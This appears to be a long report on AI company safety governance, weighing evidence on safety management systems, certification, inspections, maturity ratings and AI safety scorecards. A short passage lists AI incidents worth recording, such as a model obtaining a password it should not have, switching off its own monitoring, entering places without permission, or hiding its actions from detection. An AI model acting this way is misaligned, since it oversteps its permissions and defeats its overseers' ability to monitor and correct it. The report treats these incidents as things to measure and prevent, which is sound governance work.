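- The old and new wording side by side, including footnotes. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A comparison of a complete rewrite might be hard to read, but a table of dropped and added commitments would do.
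- A dated reason for each change, with the evidence behind it. It should say whether the company learned something about the danger, about the cost of the safeguard or about its rivals. California already requires reasons for material changes to a framework, but a vague sentence might be enough to comply.
- The test results that the company had when it made the change. Raising a limit a week after a model exceeded it needs a much better explanation than raising it a year before.
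- The strongest objection from staff or reviewers, and the answer to it.
- What would make the company reverse the change. For the imaginary company, this might be a second study in which novices did better with the model.

These records matter more if a company revises its policy often. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February. Supporters of discretion want frequent revision, but several small changes are harder to follow than one large one.

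Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, how those changes affect overall risk, and any roadmap goals the company missed. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version and may notice if the public one is misleading. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

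The White House accord requires much less. None of its four layers makes a company publish anything, so under the accord a company could adopt minimum standards in January 2027, weaken them in February and tell only its own board committee.

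## Whether approved safety systems reduce accidents

Inquiries like those into Nimrod and Columbia cover only organisations that had an accident, so they can't show how many others had equally poor paperwork and no accident, or how many disasters good paperwork prevented. To learn whether approved safety systems work, researchers have to compare accident rates with and without them. This is easiest where harm is common enough to count, so some of the best evidence comes from surgery.

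### One checklist, two results

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and count the sponges.

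*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist for surgical teams at eight hospitals in eight countries. The results were so good that thousands of hospitals adopted it. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined patient outcomes there.

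| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, almost all that do surgery in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| Source of the figures | Trained data collectors at each hospital | Routine health records |

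The Ontario study's best estimate is that the odds of dying fell by 9% with the checklist, and its data fit anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have had some effect, but the data don't fit the fall of nearly half that the first study found.

Neither study had a control group, so either result could partly reflect other changes at the hospitals. In the first study, staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but the whole hospital knew about the project.

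The researchers tracked six of the safety steps. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which nobody measured, or the Hawthorne effect might explain the drop. At another hospital, wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is much easier to explain because the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. A procedure helps most when it gets people to do something useful that they weren't already doing.

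Ontario may have done worse for several reasons, most obviously that staff did not use the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported, usually by a coordinator who was often an operating-room nurse. Dr Leape, a Harvard safety expert, wrote an editorial to accompany the study, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but Urbach and colleagues think that selection, rather than the checklist, explains much of this. A team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form.

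Each pilot hospital also had the help of a local leader, the backing of its administration and feedback on its own weak points. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of training programme, but the province didn't require teams to train together. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader safety programme.

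Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement, but this can't fully explain the different results. Deaths didn't fall significantly among its emergency patients or those who stayed overnight either. The two studies' results are also more similar than they look, because deaths in the four richer pilot hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Most of the clear benefit was in the poorer hospitals.

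Some people who had promoted the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods, writing that the study might do patients a disservice. Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* found mixed results across 25 studies. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. In a randomised trial published in 2015, Haugen and colleagues drew lots to decide the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals would start using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

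So the checklist probably helps when a team uses it as intended. But management approval may not be enough to reduce harm. A hospital board in Ontario would have seen almost no change in how many patients were harmed, even though everyone had approved the procedure and compliance was 98% or more.

### Whole management systems

People who put management approval first want AI companies to have safety management systems, like those the FAA requires of airlines. Such a system is much more than one procedure, and it is harder to test than a checklist because no two companies' systems are alike.

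Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, searched eight databases and found 13 studies of acceptable quality, only one of which they rated highly. Most results were positive, some showed no effect, and none showed harm, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against these systems.

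*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the review, shows why the reviewers were so cautious. It covered nine studies, four of them about systems that companies had adopted voluntarily. Some of these four reported big improvements, including falls of 23% and 52% in what employers paid to insure their workers against injury. But three of the four each looked at a single workplace, and the reviewers suspected publication bias, meaning that companies whose new safety systems achieved nothing were unlikely to write articles about them.

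*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, covered systems meant to prevent disasters as well as ordinary injuries. It started with 2,009 articles and kept 37. Only one reported a randomised trial, which didn't measure injuries. About half relied on surveys in which the same people described both their company's safety system and its safety record. A manager who is proud of the company will probably rate both highly, so the two will seem related even if they aren't.

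According to the review's opening summary, these systems "appear to reduce accidents", but in the body Thomas writes that even the newest research can't adequately answer the question, particularly for rare disasters. The studies' findings also differed on which parts of a system matter. Management commitment came up more often than most, including in a study of offshore oil and gas platforms that used real accident figures. This is some support for involving senior managers, but commitment means more than signing documents, and a good safety record may itself make managers look committed.

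Thomas fairly points out, in defence of these systems, that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. Likewise, a company doesn't need an experiment to show that it must find out what caused an accident to stop it from happening again. This argument is strong for accident investigations but weaker for adding another form to an already long safety manual. Thomas also warns that companies keep adding elements until the important ones get less attention.

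More research has been done since then, but the results are still hard to combine. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), the research organisation RAND Europe found 2,147 reviews of workplace safety measures and could use only 53. The introduction to the ATSB's later *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* notes that these systems are widely credited with making aviation safer, but that several recent investigations found significant problems in how airlines use them.

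### Do certificates make companies safer, or do safer companies get certificates?

Companies can pay an outside body to certify their safety management system. ISO 45001 has replaced OHSAS 18001 as the main international standard. Both are about processes, so a company can qualify without showing that fewer people get hurt.

Well-run factories find it easier to pass certification and have more to gain from advertising it, so certified factories may have had fewer injuries even before they applied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have five. If the certified factories had only three and a half before they applied, certification can account for at most half an injury of the difference, and selection accounts for the rest.

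Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so the researchers matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how their records changed over time. By this comparison, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

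This is probably the best evidence that a formal management system reduces ordinary injuries. Its main weakness is that researchers can only match workplaces on characteristics they can observe. If a factory hires an excellent safety manager, that manager might both get it certified and reduce its injuries, and researchers would wrongly attribute the reduction to certification.

A study of chemical plants was less encouraging. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, has run a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care since 1988 and requires all its members to take part. At first, nobody from outside checked them. In 1992, campaigners asked 192 participating plants nine questions about policies that the plants had promised to make public, and only about one in ten answered them all. From 2005, the association required every member to get certified by an independent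 auditor every three years.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared participating plants with similar plants outside the programme before and after this change. Using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, it found no significant effect on accidents, including fatal ones. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Earlier research had found that the programme did reduce accidents in its first years, so other plants may have caught up by 2005. There is also some evidence that certification reduced pollution, and Li and colleagues suggest that outside checks help most where a voluntary programme isn't already working.

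The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would, like Responsible Care, be an industry scheme with outside auditors. Nobody knows yet whether certification would add little to AI safety, as with accidents at chemical plants, or help, as it seems to have done with the plants' pollution.

### Inspections chosen at random

Inspections are hard to study because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. This makes inspections look useless or even harmful. California's workplace safety agency also picks some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces, all in high-injury industries, with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected.

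Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both figures are imprecise, and the true effect on injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The researchers found no sign that inspections eliminated jobs, reduced sales or put firms out of business.

Only the inspected group in the study was chosen at random, although the study is often described as a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's appraisal, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

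The inspection evidence gives decent support for having outsiders check AI companies. However, the inspectors came from a government agency that can fine employers, and they looked for hazards like unguarded machines. Auditors hired under the White House accord can't issue fines, and the problems they look for will be much harder to see.

### Why fewer injuries don't mean fewer disasters

Nearly all of this evidence is about frequent harm, whereas AI companies' frameworks are mostly about catastrophes that have never happened. Success at preventing one kind of harm may be weak evidence of success at preventing the other.

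Before the Texas City explosion, BP mistook a falling injury rate for a sign that its refineries were safe. In "Linking OII and RMP*Info Data", Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested whether chemical facilities with few everyday injuries also had fewer major accidents, such as those that killed someone, forced an evacuation or did at least $100,000 of damage. They matched the injury records of 1,086 American facilities with their major accident records from 1996 to 2000, and adjusted for how much dangerous material each site held. They found only weak evidence that sites with few injuries had fewer major accidents.

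One suggested reason is financial. Preventing injuries soon reduces what a company pays in compensation, but preventing an explosion doesn't change its accounts, so managers who respond to those figures will work on injuries. Audits may not solve this. Thomas describes a European study of hazardous sites in which scores from a standard audit of the safety management system predicted neither injuries nor leaks.

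American and European regulators began requiring management systems at chemical plants in the 1990s and expected major accidents to fall significantly. Elliott and colleagues report that the available figures don't seem to show such a fall. Many safety professionals reply that companies haven't adopted "effective" systems. They may be right, but no one can test the claim without defining "effective" before seeing the accident figures.

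If ten AI companies each go three years without a catastrophe, that record can't rule out a risk that almost everyone would find appalling. When an event has probability *p* of happening in any one year, the chance of going *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten companies over three years make 30 company-years, and even if the true risk were 9.5% per company per year, there would still be a 5% chance of no catastrophe in that time.

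Showing that a safety system reduces such a risk is harder still. Suppose the risk is one in 1,000 per company per year and a new system halves it. Researchers would need about 47,000 company-years with the system and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With twelve companies, collecting that much data would take nearly 8,000 years.

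### What a study of AI developers would need

No one has data on AI developers that would support even the simpler kind of study. Anthropic has reported four intrusions, for example, but without knowing how many opportunities its models had, nobody can calculate a rate to compare with another company's. The companies also adopted their frameworks within a few years of each other, while their models were becoming far more capable, so a rise in incidents could mean that the frameworks failed or that the models could do more.

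Near misses are more promising, provided they are events that could lead to a major accident, such as a leak of flammable gas, rather than minor mishaps such as a cut hand. Safety engineers call such events "accident precursors", and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how to find and learn from them. For AI, precursors might include a model that obtains a password it shouldn't have, a model that switches off its own monitoring, or a filter that lets through instructions for a weapon before a second filter stops them.

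To compare companies, or one company before and after a new procedure, researchers would need records with at least the following:

- The number of opportunities for something to go wrong, such as hours of work by AI agents or requests to a public model.
- Every event that meets a definition fixed in advance, including those that did no harm. California's reporting threshold would leave out almost all of them.
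- The model version, what it could do and what it had access to, so that researchers don't blame a procedure for the effects of a more powerful model.
- The procedure in force at the time, who approved it, and whether staff actually followed it. Someone outside the team should check this last point, given what happened in Ontario.
- How the company found out. A company that looks harder will find more incidents and seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

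A company could estimate how many incidents its staff miss by having a separate team stage 50 fake ones without warning. If the staff on duty catch 40, they are probably catching about 80% of real incidents too, so 20 recorded incidents would suggest that about 25 took place. That estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than staged ones, as they might be if a model concealed its actions.

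With such records, a large developer could run its own experiment. Suppose its AI agents go somewhere they have no permission to go in one of every 200 tasks, and managers approve a new rule that they hope will halve this rate. The company could choose at random which teams start using the rule first, as the Norwegian hospitals did. It would need about 9,400 tasks in each group, or more if some teams are generally more careless than others. Half the teams would start without the safeguard, which some people will object to. Any gradual introduction also leaves some teams waiting, and randomizing the order would at least let the company find out whether the rule works.

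## How governance maturity levels are defined and assessed

Catastrophes are too rare to show which AI company manages its risks best, so people usually compare companies by rating their processes. The rating is often a maturity level, a step on a scale of how consistently an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves its processes.

The idea of maturity levels comes from software development. In 1986, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began looking for a way to help the US government judge software contractors before hiring them. The software didn't exist yet, so the institute assessed how each contractor worked. Its maturity scale grew into Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which the professional association ISACA now runs.

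### What separates the levels

CMMI rates a whole organisation, or a large part of one, from level 1 to level 5. The international standard ISO/IEC 33020 rates a single process, from level 0 to level 5 in the edition published by ISO/IEC (2015). The levels on both scales follow roughly the same order, shown here for dangerous-capability testing at the imaginary company from the first section.

| What the company does | Example | CMMI | ISO/IEC 33020 |
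|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on individuals | One keen engineer tests some models and not others | 1 Initial | 0 Incomplete, or 1 Performed if the tests achieve their purpose |
| Plans and documents the work in each project | Each model's team writes its own test procedure and keeps the results | 2 Managed | 2 Managed |
| Uses one approved procedure everywhere | Every team follows the procedure that the chief executive signed, and may adapt it only within set limits | 3 Defined | 3 Established |
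| Measures the process | The company knows how much scores vary when it repeats a test, and investigates unusual results | 4 Quantitatively managed | 4 Predictable |
| Improves the process from results | After missing a model's hacking ability, the company tries two new tests and keeps the one that catches more | 5 Optimizing | 5 Innovating |

Companies at the bottom of the scale can still do good work. A talented engineer at a level 1 company may notice a danger that a level 3 company's standard test misses. But the level 1 company can't count on this happening again, especially if the engineer leaves.

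Management approval matters most at the lower maturity levels. Under version 1.3 of CMMI, from 2010, a process counts as managed only if the organisation has a policy for it and provides the people and money it needs. Someone must also check objectively whether staff follow the process, and higher-level managers must review how it is going. Meeting these requirements gets a company to level 2 and covers much of what supporters of management approval ask for. A single approved procedure that every team actually uses gets it to level 3. Management approval alone cannot get it to levels 4 and 5, because those depend on data.

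Good data may be hard for an AI developer to get. The imaginary company made seven releases in a year. If its reviewers missed an important check in one release out of ten, the company would still have a 48% chance of seeing no lapses in all seven. It could get better data from tasks that staff repeat thousands of times, such as reviewing conversations that a filter has flagged.

### How assessors reach a rating

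A CMMI appraisal team reads plans, test reports and other records, and interviews the people who do the work. It needs both because nobody may be following a documented procedure, and a routine that staff describe may have left no records. Since version 2.0, released in 2018, random sampling has helped decide which projects the team examines, so a company can't present only its best ones.

(These levels are different from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier, which grade how hard an auditor has looked.)

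Under ISO/IEC 33020, assessors rate a process on several "attributes", such as how well the company plans it. They can express each rating as a percentage, which falls into one of four bands:

- Not achieved: 0 to 15%
- Partially achieved: above 15%, up to 50%
- Largely achieved: above 50%, up to 85%
- Fully achieved: above 85%

Suppose assessors visit a developer and rate its dangerous-capability testing. The attributes below follow the 2015 edition, and the scores are invented.

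| Level | Attribute | Evidence the assessors look for | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process performance | Usable test results for the models that needed testing | 90 | Fully |
| 2 | Performance management | Schedules, named testers, enough staff and computing power | 80 | Largely |
| 2 | Work product management | Reports that identify the model version, with signs that someone reviewed and stored them | 60 | Largely |
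| 3 | Process definition | One standard procedure, with rules for adapting it | 88 | Fully |
| 3 | Process deployment | Trained staff in every team who use that procedure | 90 | Fully |

The process reaches only level 2, although its scores average 81.6. To reach a level, a process must at least largely achieve every attribute at that level and fully achieve every attribute at lower levels. The developer scored 88 and 90 at level 3, but those scores can't raise the process above level 2 until both level 2 scores are above 85.

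A second developer with scores of 90, 86, 86, 51 and 51 would average only 72.8 and reach level 3. The reason for this result, which seems unfair to the first developer, is that high marks at level 3 mean less if the supporting records are poor. Suppose the first developer lost marks because many of its test reports don't identify the model version. Nobody can then check whether its teams applied their excellent procedure to the version they released.

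The exact cut-off is harder to defend. A one-point difference, between 85% and 86%, determines whether an attribute keeps the process from reaching a higher level, but two competent assessors could easily differ by more than that. They may also have used different rating methods. ISO/IEC (2019) lists three, which range from judging each expected result separately, project by project, to making one overall judgement for each attribute.

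Assessors first produce a profile of all the ratings, then derive a level from it (ISO/IEC, 2019). A board should ask for the profile, because directors can see from the rating of 60 for work products that the test records need fixing, but can learn very little about what to do from "Level 2" alone.

### Adding safety to the scale

A company could reach CMMI level 5 by delivering software on schedule, without assessing whether the software could hurt anyone. Australia's Defence Materiel Organisation, which bought equipment for the country's armed forces, therefore wrote a safety extension to CMMI called +SAFE. The Software Engineering Institute published a version in 2007.

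The extension adds safety management, which covers planning, incidents and suppliers. It also adds safety engineering, which covers finding hazards, assessing their risks, setting safety requirements, designing the product to meet them and gathering evidence that it is safe enough to accept. An assessor using +SAFE would ask the imaginary company which hazards its tests were meant to control and how it had found them. A company can follow a testing procedure perfectly without having looked for hazards outside it, so those questions might have exposed the missing hacking test. More recent versions of CMMI include their own safety material.

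Other scales rate culture. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a "pathological" organisation, people hide bad news and punish whoever brings it. In a "bureaucratic" one, they tend to ignore the messenger. In a "generative" one, they train people to report problems and then investigate what is reported.

The psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues expanded this into five levels, which Shell used in a safety programme for the oil industry. The invented examples below show how companies at each level might respond when a model scores 31% on a test with a limit of 20%.

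| Hudson's step | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Pathological | The head of product tells the reviewer to repeat the test until the model passes. |
| Reactive | The release goes ahead, and the company tightens its testing after a customer misuses the model. |
| Calculative | The release stops and everyone completes the right forms, but nobody asks whether the test covers the right dangers. |
| Proactive | The team saw the score rising during training and already has a filter to test. |
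| Generative | The chief executive thanks the reviewer and asks what else the test might have missed, and junior staff have suggestions. |

On this ladder, culture counts for more than signed documents, so excellent paperwork alone gets a company only to the middle level, "calculative". A developer could reach level 3 or even 4 for its testing process under ISO/IEC 33020 and still be calculative.

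Mark Fleming developed his safety culture model for Britain's offshore oil industry around 2000, borrowing its structure from the software scale. Its levels are emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving, and they depend largely on how far managers and front-line staff share responsibility for safety. Fleming thought the model, including its first level, was relevant only to companies that already had an adequate safety management system and complied with the law, and whose accidents did not have mostly technical causes.

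These ladders give managers and staff an easy way to talk about a vague subject, but an organisation may not have a single culture to rate. An AI company's security team might be proactive while its product team is reactive, and "calculative" would then describe neither team.

### Levels and grades for AI companies

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) applied a maturity scale to 1,000 companies, all with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. Researchers from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture surveyed executives in February and March 2024, mostly about problems such as discrimination, privacy and unreliable systems.

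Each company received two scores out of 100, one for how it organises the work and one for the safeguards in its AI systems. Both scores used the same five levels:

| Level | Score | Organisation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | Up to 12.5 | Little awareness and no plans | None for the risks it has identified |
| 2 Assessing | Up to 37.5 | Weighing its options | Few or no formal measures |
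| 3 Determined | Up to 62.5 | Has the foundations | A few fully working, most of them ad hoc or new |
| 4 Managed | Up to 87.5 | Comprehensive, and spreading across the company | A wide range fully working |
| 5 Optimized | Up to 100 | Established and looking ahead | Comprehensive, with continuous monitoring |

Both scores are averages, so strong areas can make up for weak ones, which the ISO/IEC rule doesn't allow. A company with full marks on half the organisational questions and zero on the rest would be at level 3, even if it did no monitoring.

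The safeguards score can favor companies whose executives recognize fewer risks. The survey asked only about safeguards against risks that the executive considered relevant, and a safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully working and zero otherwise. A company whose executive saw two risks and had dealt with both completely would be at level 5. A company whose executive saw eight risks and had half the safeguards fully working would be at level 3, although it might have more safeguards and understand its risks better than the first company.

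In early 2024, before most businesses used AI agents, Reuel and colleagues found significant progress, but also a gap between what companies had planned and what they had put into practice. More organisations have since adopted responsible AI policies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though progress has been uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a newer scale for agents, rates a business on how it controls each agent, how it handles groups of agents that interact, how people supervise them and how it runs the whole fleet. Instead of taking a simple average, it gives most of the weight to the weakest of these four areas, because failures spread. Of the documented agent failures it examines, 82% involved more than one area.

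Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 deployments, and all of them fell in the lowest band. Businesses may well be bad at governing agents, but the researchers relied on public information, so any good practice a business kept private would not have raised its score. A scale that puts every deployment in the same band also doesn't much help customers choose between suppliers.

The best-known ratings of the large AI developers use school grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected the evidence up to 3 June.

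| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Despite its broad title, the last column covers only a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Evidence on risk owners and independent oversight counts towards the safety frameworks grade.

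The experts grade against fixed standards, not on a curve, but each decides how much weight to give each indicator. This lets them ignore trivial points, but a grade can also change because an expert's priorities changed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Two indicators concern the institute's own activities. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which opposed building superintelligence for now. They are a small part of the index, but a company could reasonably object that neither measures a safety practice.

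### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's safety frameworks grade. Its own study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is far more specific than the index about the basis for each score. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gives a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

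The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues described earlier. Half of the study's authors also worked on that framework, so they are assessing companies against their own idea of good practice, although much of it comes from older industries. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

The study groups its criteria into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score, and each criterion has a weight within its group. Each criterion also has a checklist. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and then 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the detail improves. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

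The weights have a large effect on the overall score. Having an executive risk officer counts for a sixth of the advice and challenge score. That score is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0% to 100% on this criterion would gain 0.8 points out of 100 overall. An internal audit function would add up to 2.5 points.

Anthropic came top with 34% and OpenAI had 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion from any of the twelve. This "peer ceiling" is 54%. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because its summary uses the best single company's score for risk analysis in place of the ceiling.)

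The gap between the median score and the peer ceiling was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%. In risk analysis, the median was 17% and the ceiling 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow risk officers and audit teams from banking or aviation, but nobody has yet worked out how to do some of the risk analysis. If so, companies could fix much of their governance soon. Anthropic had the highest governance score, 49%, while Google DeepMind had 12%.

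| What the framework should provide | Best score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% (six companies) | None |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | 1 |
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 7 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 90% (G42) | 9 |

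Most of the frameworks explain how the company will make decisions, but many don't name anyone inside the company who could independently challenge or check them. Even the better scores are uncertain. Microsoft mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the study could not determine whether this person makes the decisions or challenges them.

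Averaging hides some of these gaps. G42 had the second-best governance score, 38%, despite scoring 0% for oversight by its board or any body outside it. OpenAI's 35% includes 0% for both a risk officer and internal audit, offset by 90% each for its advisory committee and board committee. OpenAI's arrangement may be sensible, since a good committee can do some of a risk officer's work. But under a rule like ISO/IEC 33020's, neither company could make up for a zero on a basic requirement with high scores elsewhere.

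The study also describes how much discretion companies keep for themselves. Frameworks often use words such as "may" and "as appropriate" in their provisions on pausing development. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a dangerous model might not meet the threshold once a rival had released a similar one. If one company lowers its standards, the others' standards can fall too, even if the text of their frameworks stays the same.

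Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers compare versions:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: testing of safeguards by outsiders | A commitment to it | No commitment, though xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted documents |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a serious threat | Immediately | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind: who governs | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
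| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | A substantial speed-up, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: updating a safety case after release | Will do so | May do so if monitoring shows a need |

All of these changes lowered the companies' scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that the companies may have had good reasons for the changes, or may have changed only what they told the public, but neither company published a clear justification. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the version of its policy that still included the commitment to pause.

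### Whether the scores predict anything

The best evidence that maturity levels reflect real differences in performance comes from software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products that one large company developed over 12 years, while its level on the predecessor of CMMI was rising. A 1% increase in maturity was associated with about a 1.6% increase in quality, measured by how few defects testers found. Better processes took extra effort, but the company saved more effort than that by having fewer mistakes to fix, so it also finished sooner.

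Many of those defects were small. In a 2012 study of 7,545 defects at a software company, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter found that higher maturity also made severe defects less likely. The benefit was smaller when the software's requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. AI developers may therefore benefit less, because they often can't say precisely what a safe model must do. Both studies also looked at a single company, where other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to the results.

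There is much less evidence for the safety-culture ladders. Filho and Waterson (2018) reviewed about 40 publications that used them in industries including construction, oil and healthcare. Few had tested whether the ratings were reliable (two assessors would agree) or valid (they measured what they were supposed to). A company may still learn a lot from arguing about which step it is on, but the evidence doesn't justify using the answer to predict its accidents.

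Nobody has tested whether SaferAI's scores predict how safely a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues say they rate documents, not practice, so a company with strong private procedures would score badly if its public framework was short, and a company with a detailed framework would score well even if it ignored it. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The criteria also reward having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can earn high marks for defining a threshold even if it is so high that nothing would reach it.

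Raters don't always agree about the same company either. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The difference is largely in what they count, which the rankings alone don't show. SaferAI looked only for commitments in the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered things like safety research.

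The best commitments may come from the companies least likely to have to act on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders. Smaller developers may be more careful, or they may find it easy to promise a pause because they don't expect to build a model that would trigger one.

A company could also raise its score by editing only its framework. Suppose a developer at the median of 18% added detailed descriptions of a risk officer, a risk committee, an internal audit team and a board committee, and got full marks for all four. It would gain about seven points and move into third place, even if none of them had yet questioned a release. However, California's fines for breaking a published framework make empty promises riskier.

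To find out whether scores predict safety, researchers would have to rate companies first and count their incidents afterwards, using the kind of records described in the previous section. With only twelve companies, they would not have an 80% chance of detecting a link by the usual statistical standard unless the true correlation between scores and incidents were at least about 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 companies, far more than build frontier models.

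## How company objectives become safety requirements and procedures

A company can follow its safety procedures consistently, and earn a high maturity level, without anyone having worked out whether those procedures keep the danger low enough. The imaginary AI company from the first section has the objective that a novice should get no more help from its model than from a web search. Its procedure is to hold back any model that completes more than 20% of a set of weapons-related tasks. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 19% meets the objective, or that one scoring 25% doesn't.

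Engineers who design automatic protection for chemical plants, trains and cars use a method called functional safety to turn objectives into safety requirements. Its main standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles. Engineers start with a harm and work down to what each piece of equipment and software must do to prevent it.

### From a hazard to a line of code

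The solvent plant described earlier bought an automatic shut-off because its new catalyst left operators only four minutes to stop the chlorine if the cooling pump failed. In this example, an alarm sounds as soon as the pump stops, and the shut-off acts only if the vessel then reaches a temperature limit. The details and signatories below are invented. Under the standards, people's competence and independence matter more than their job titles.

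| Step | What it says about the shut-off | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | If the cooling pump fails while chlorine is flowing, the vessel can burst | Leader of the hazard team |
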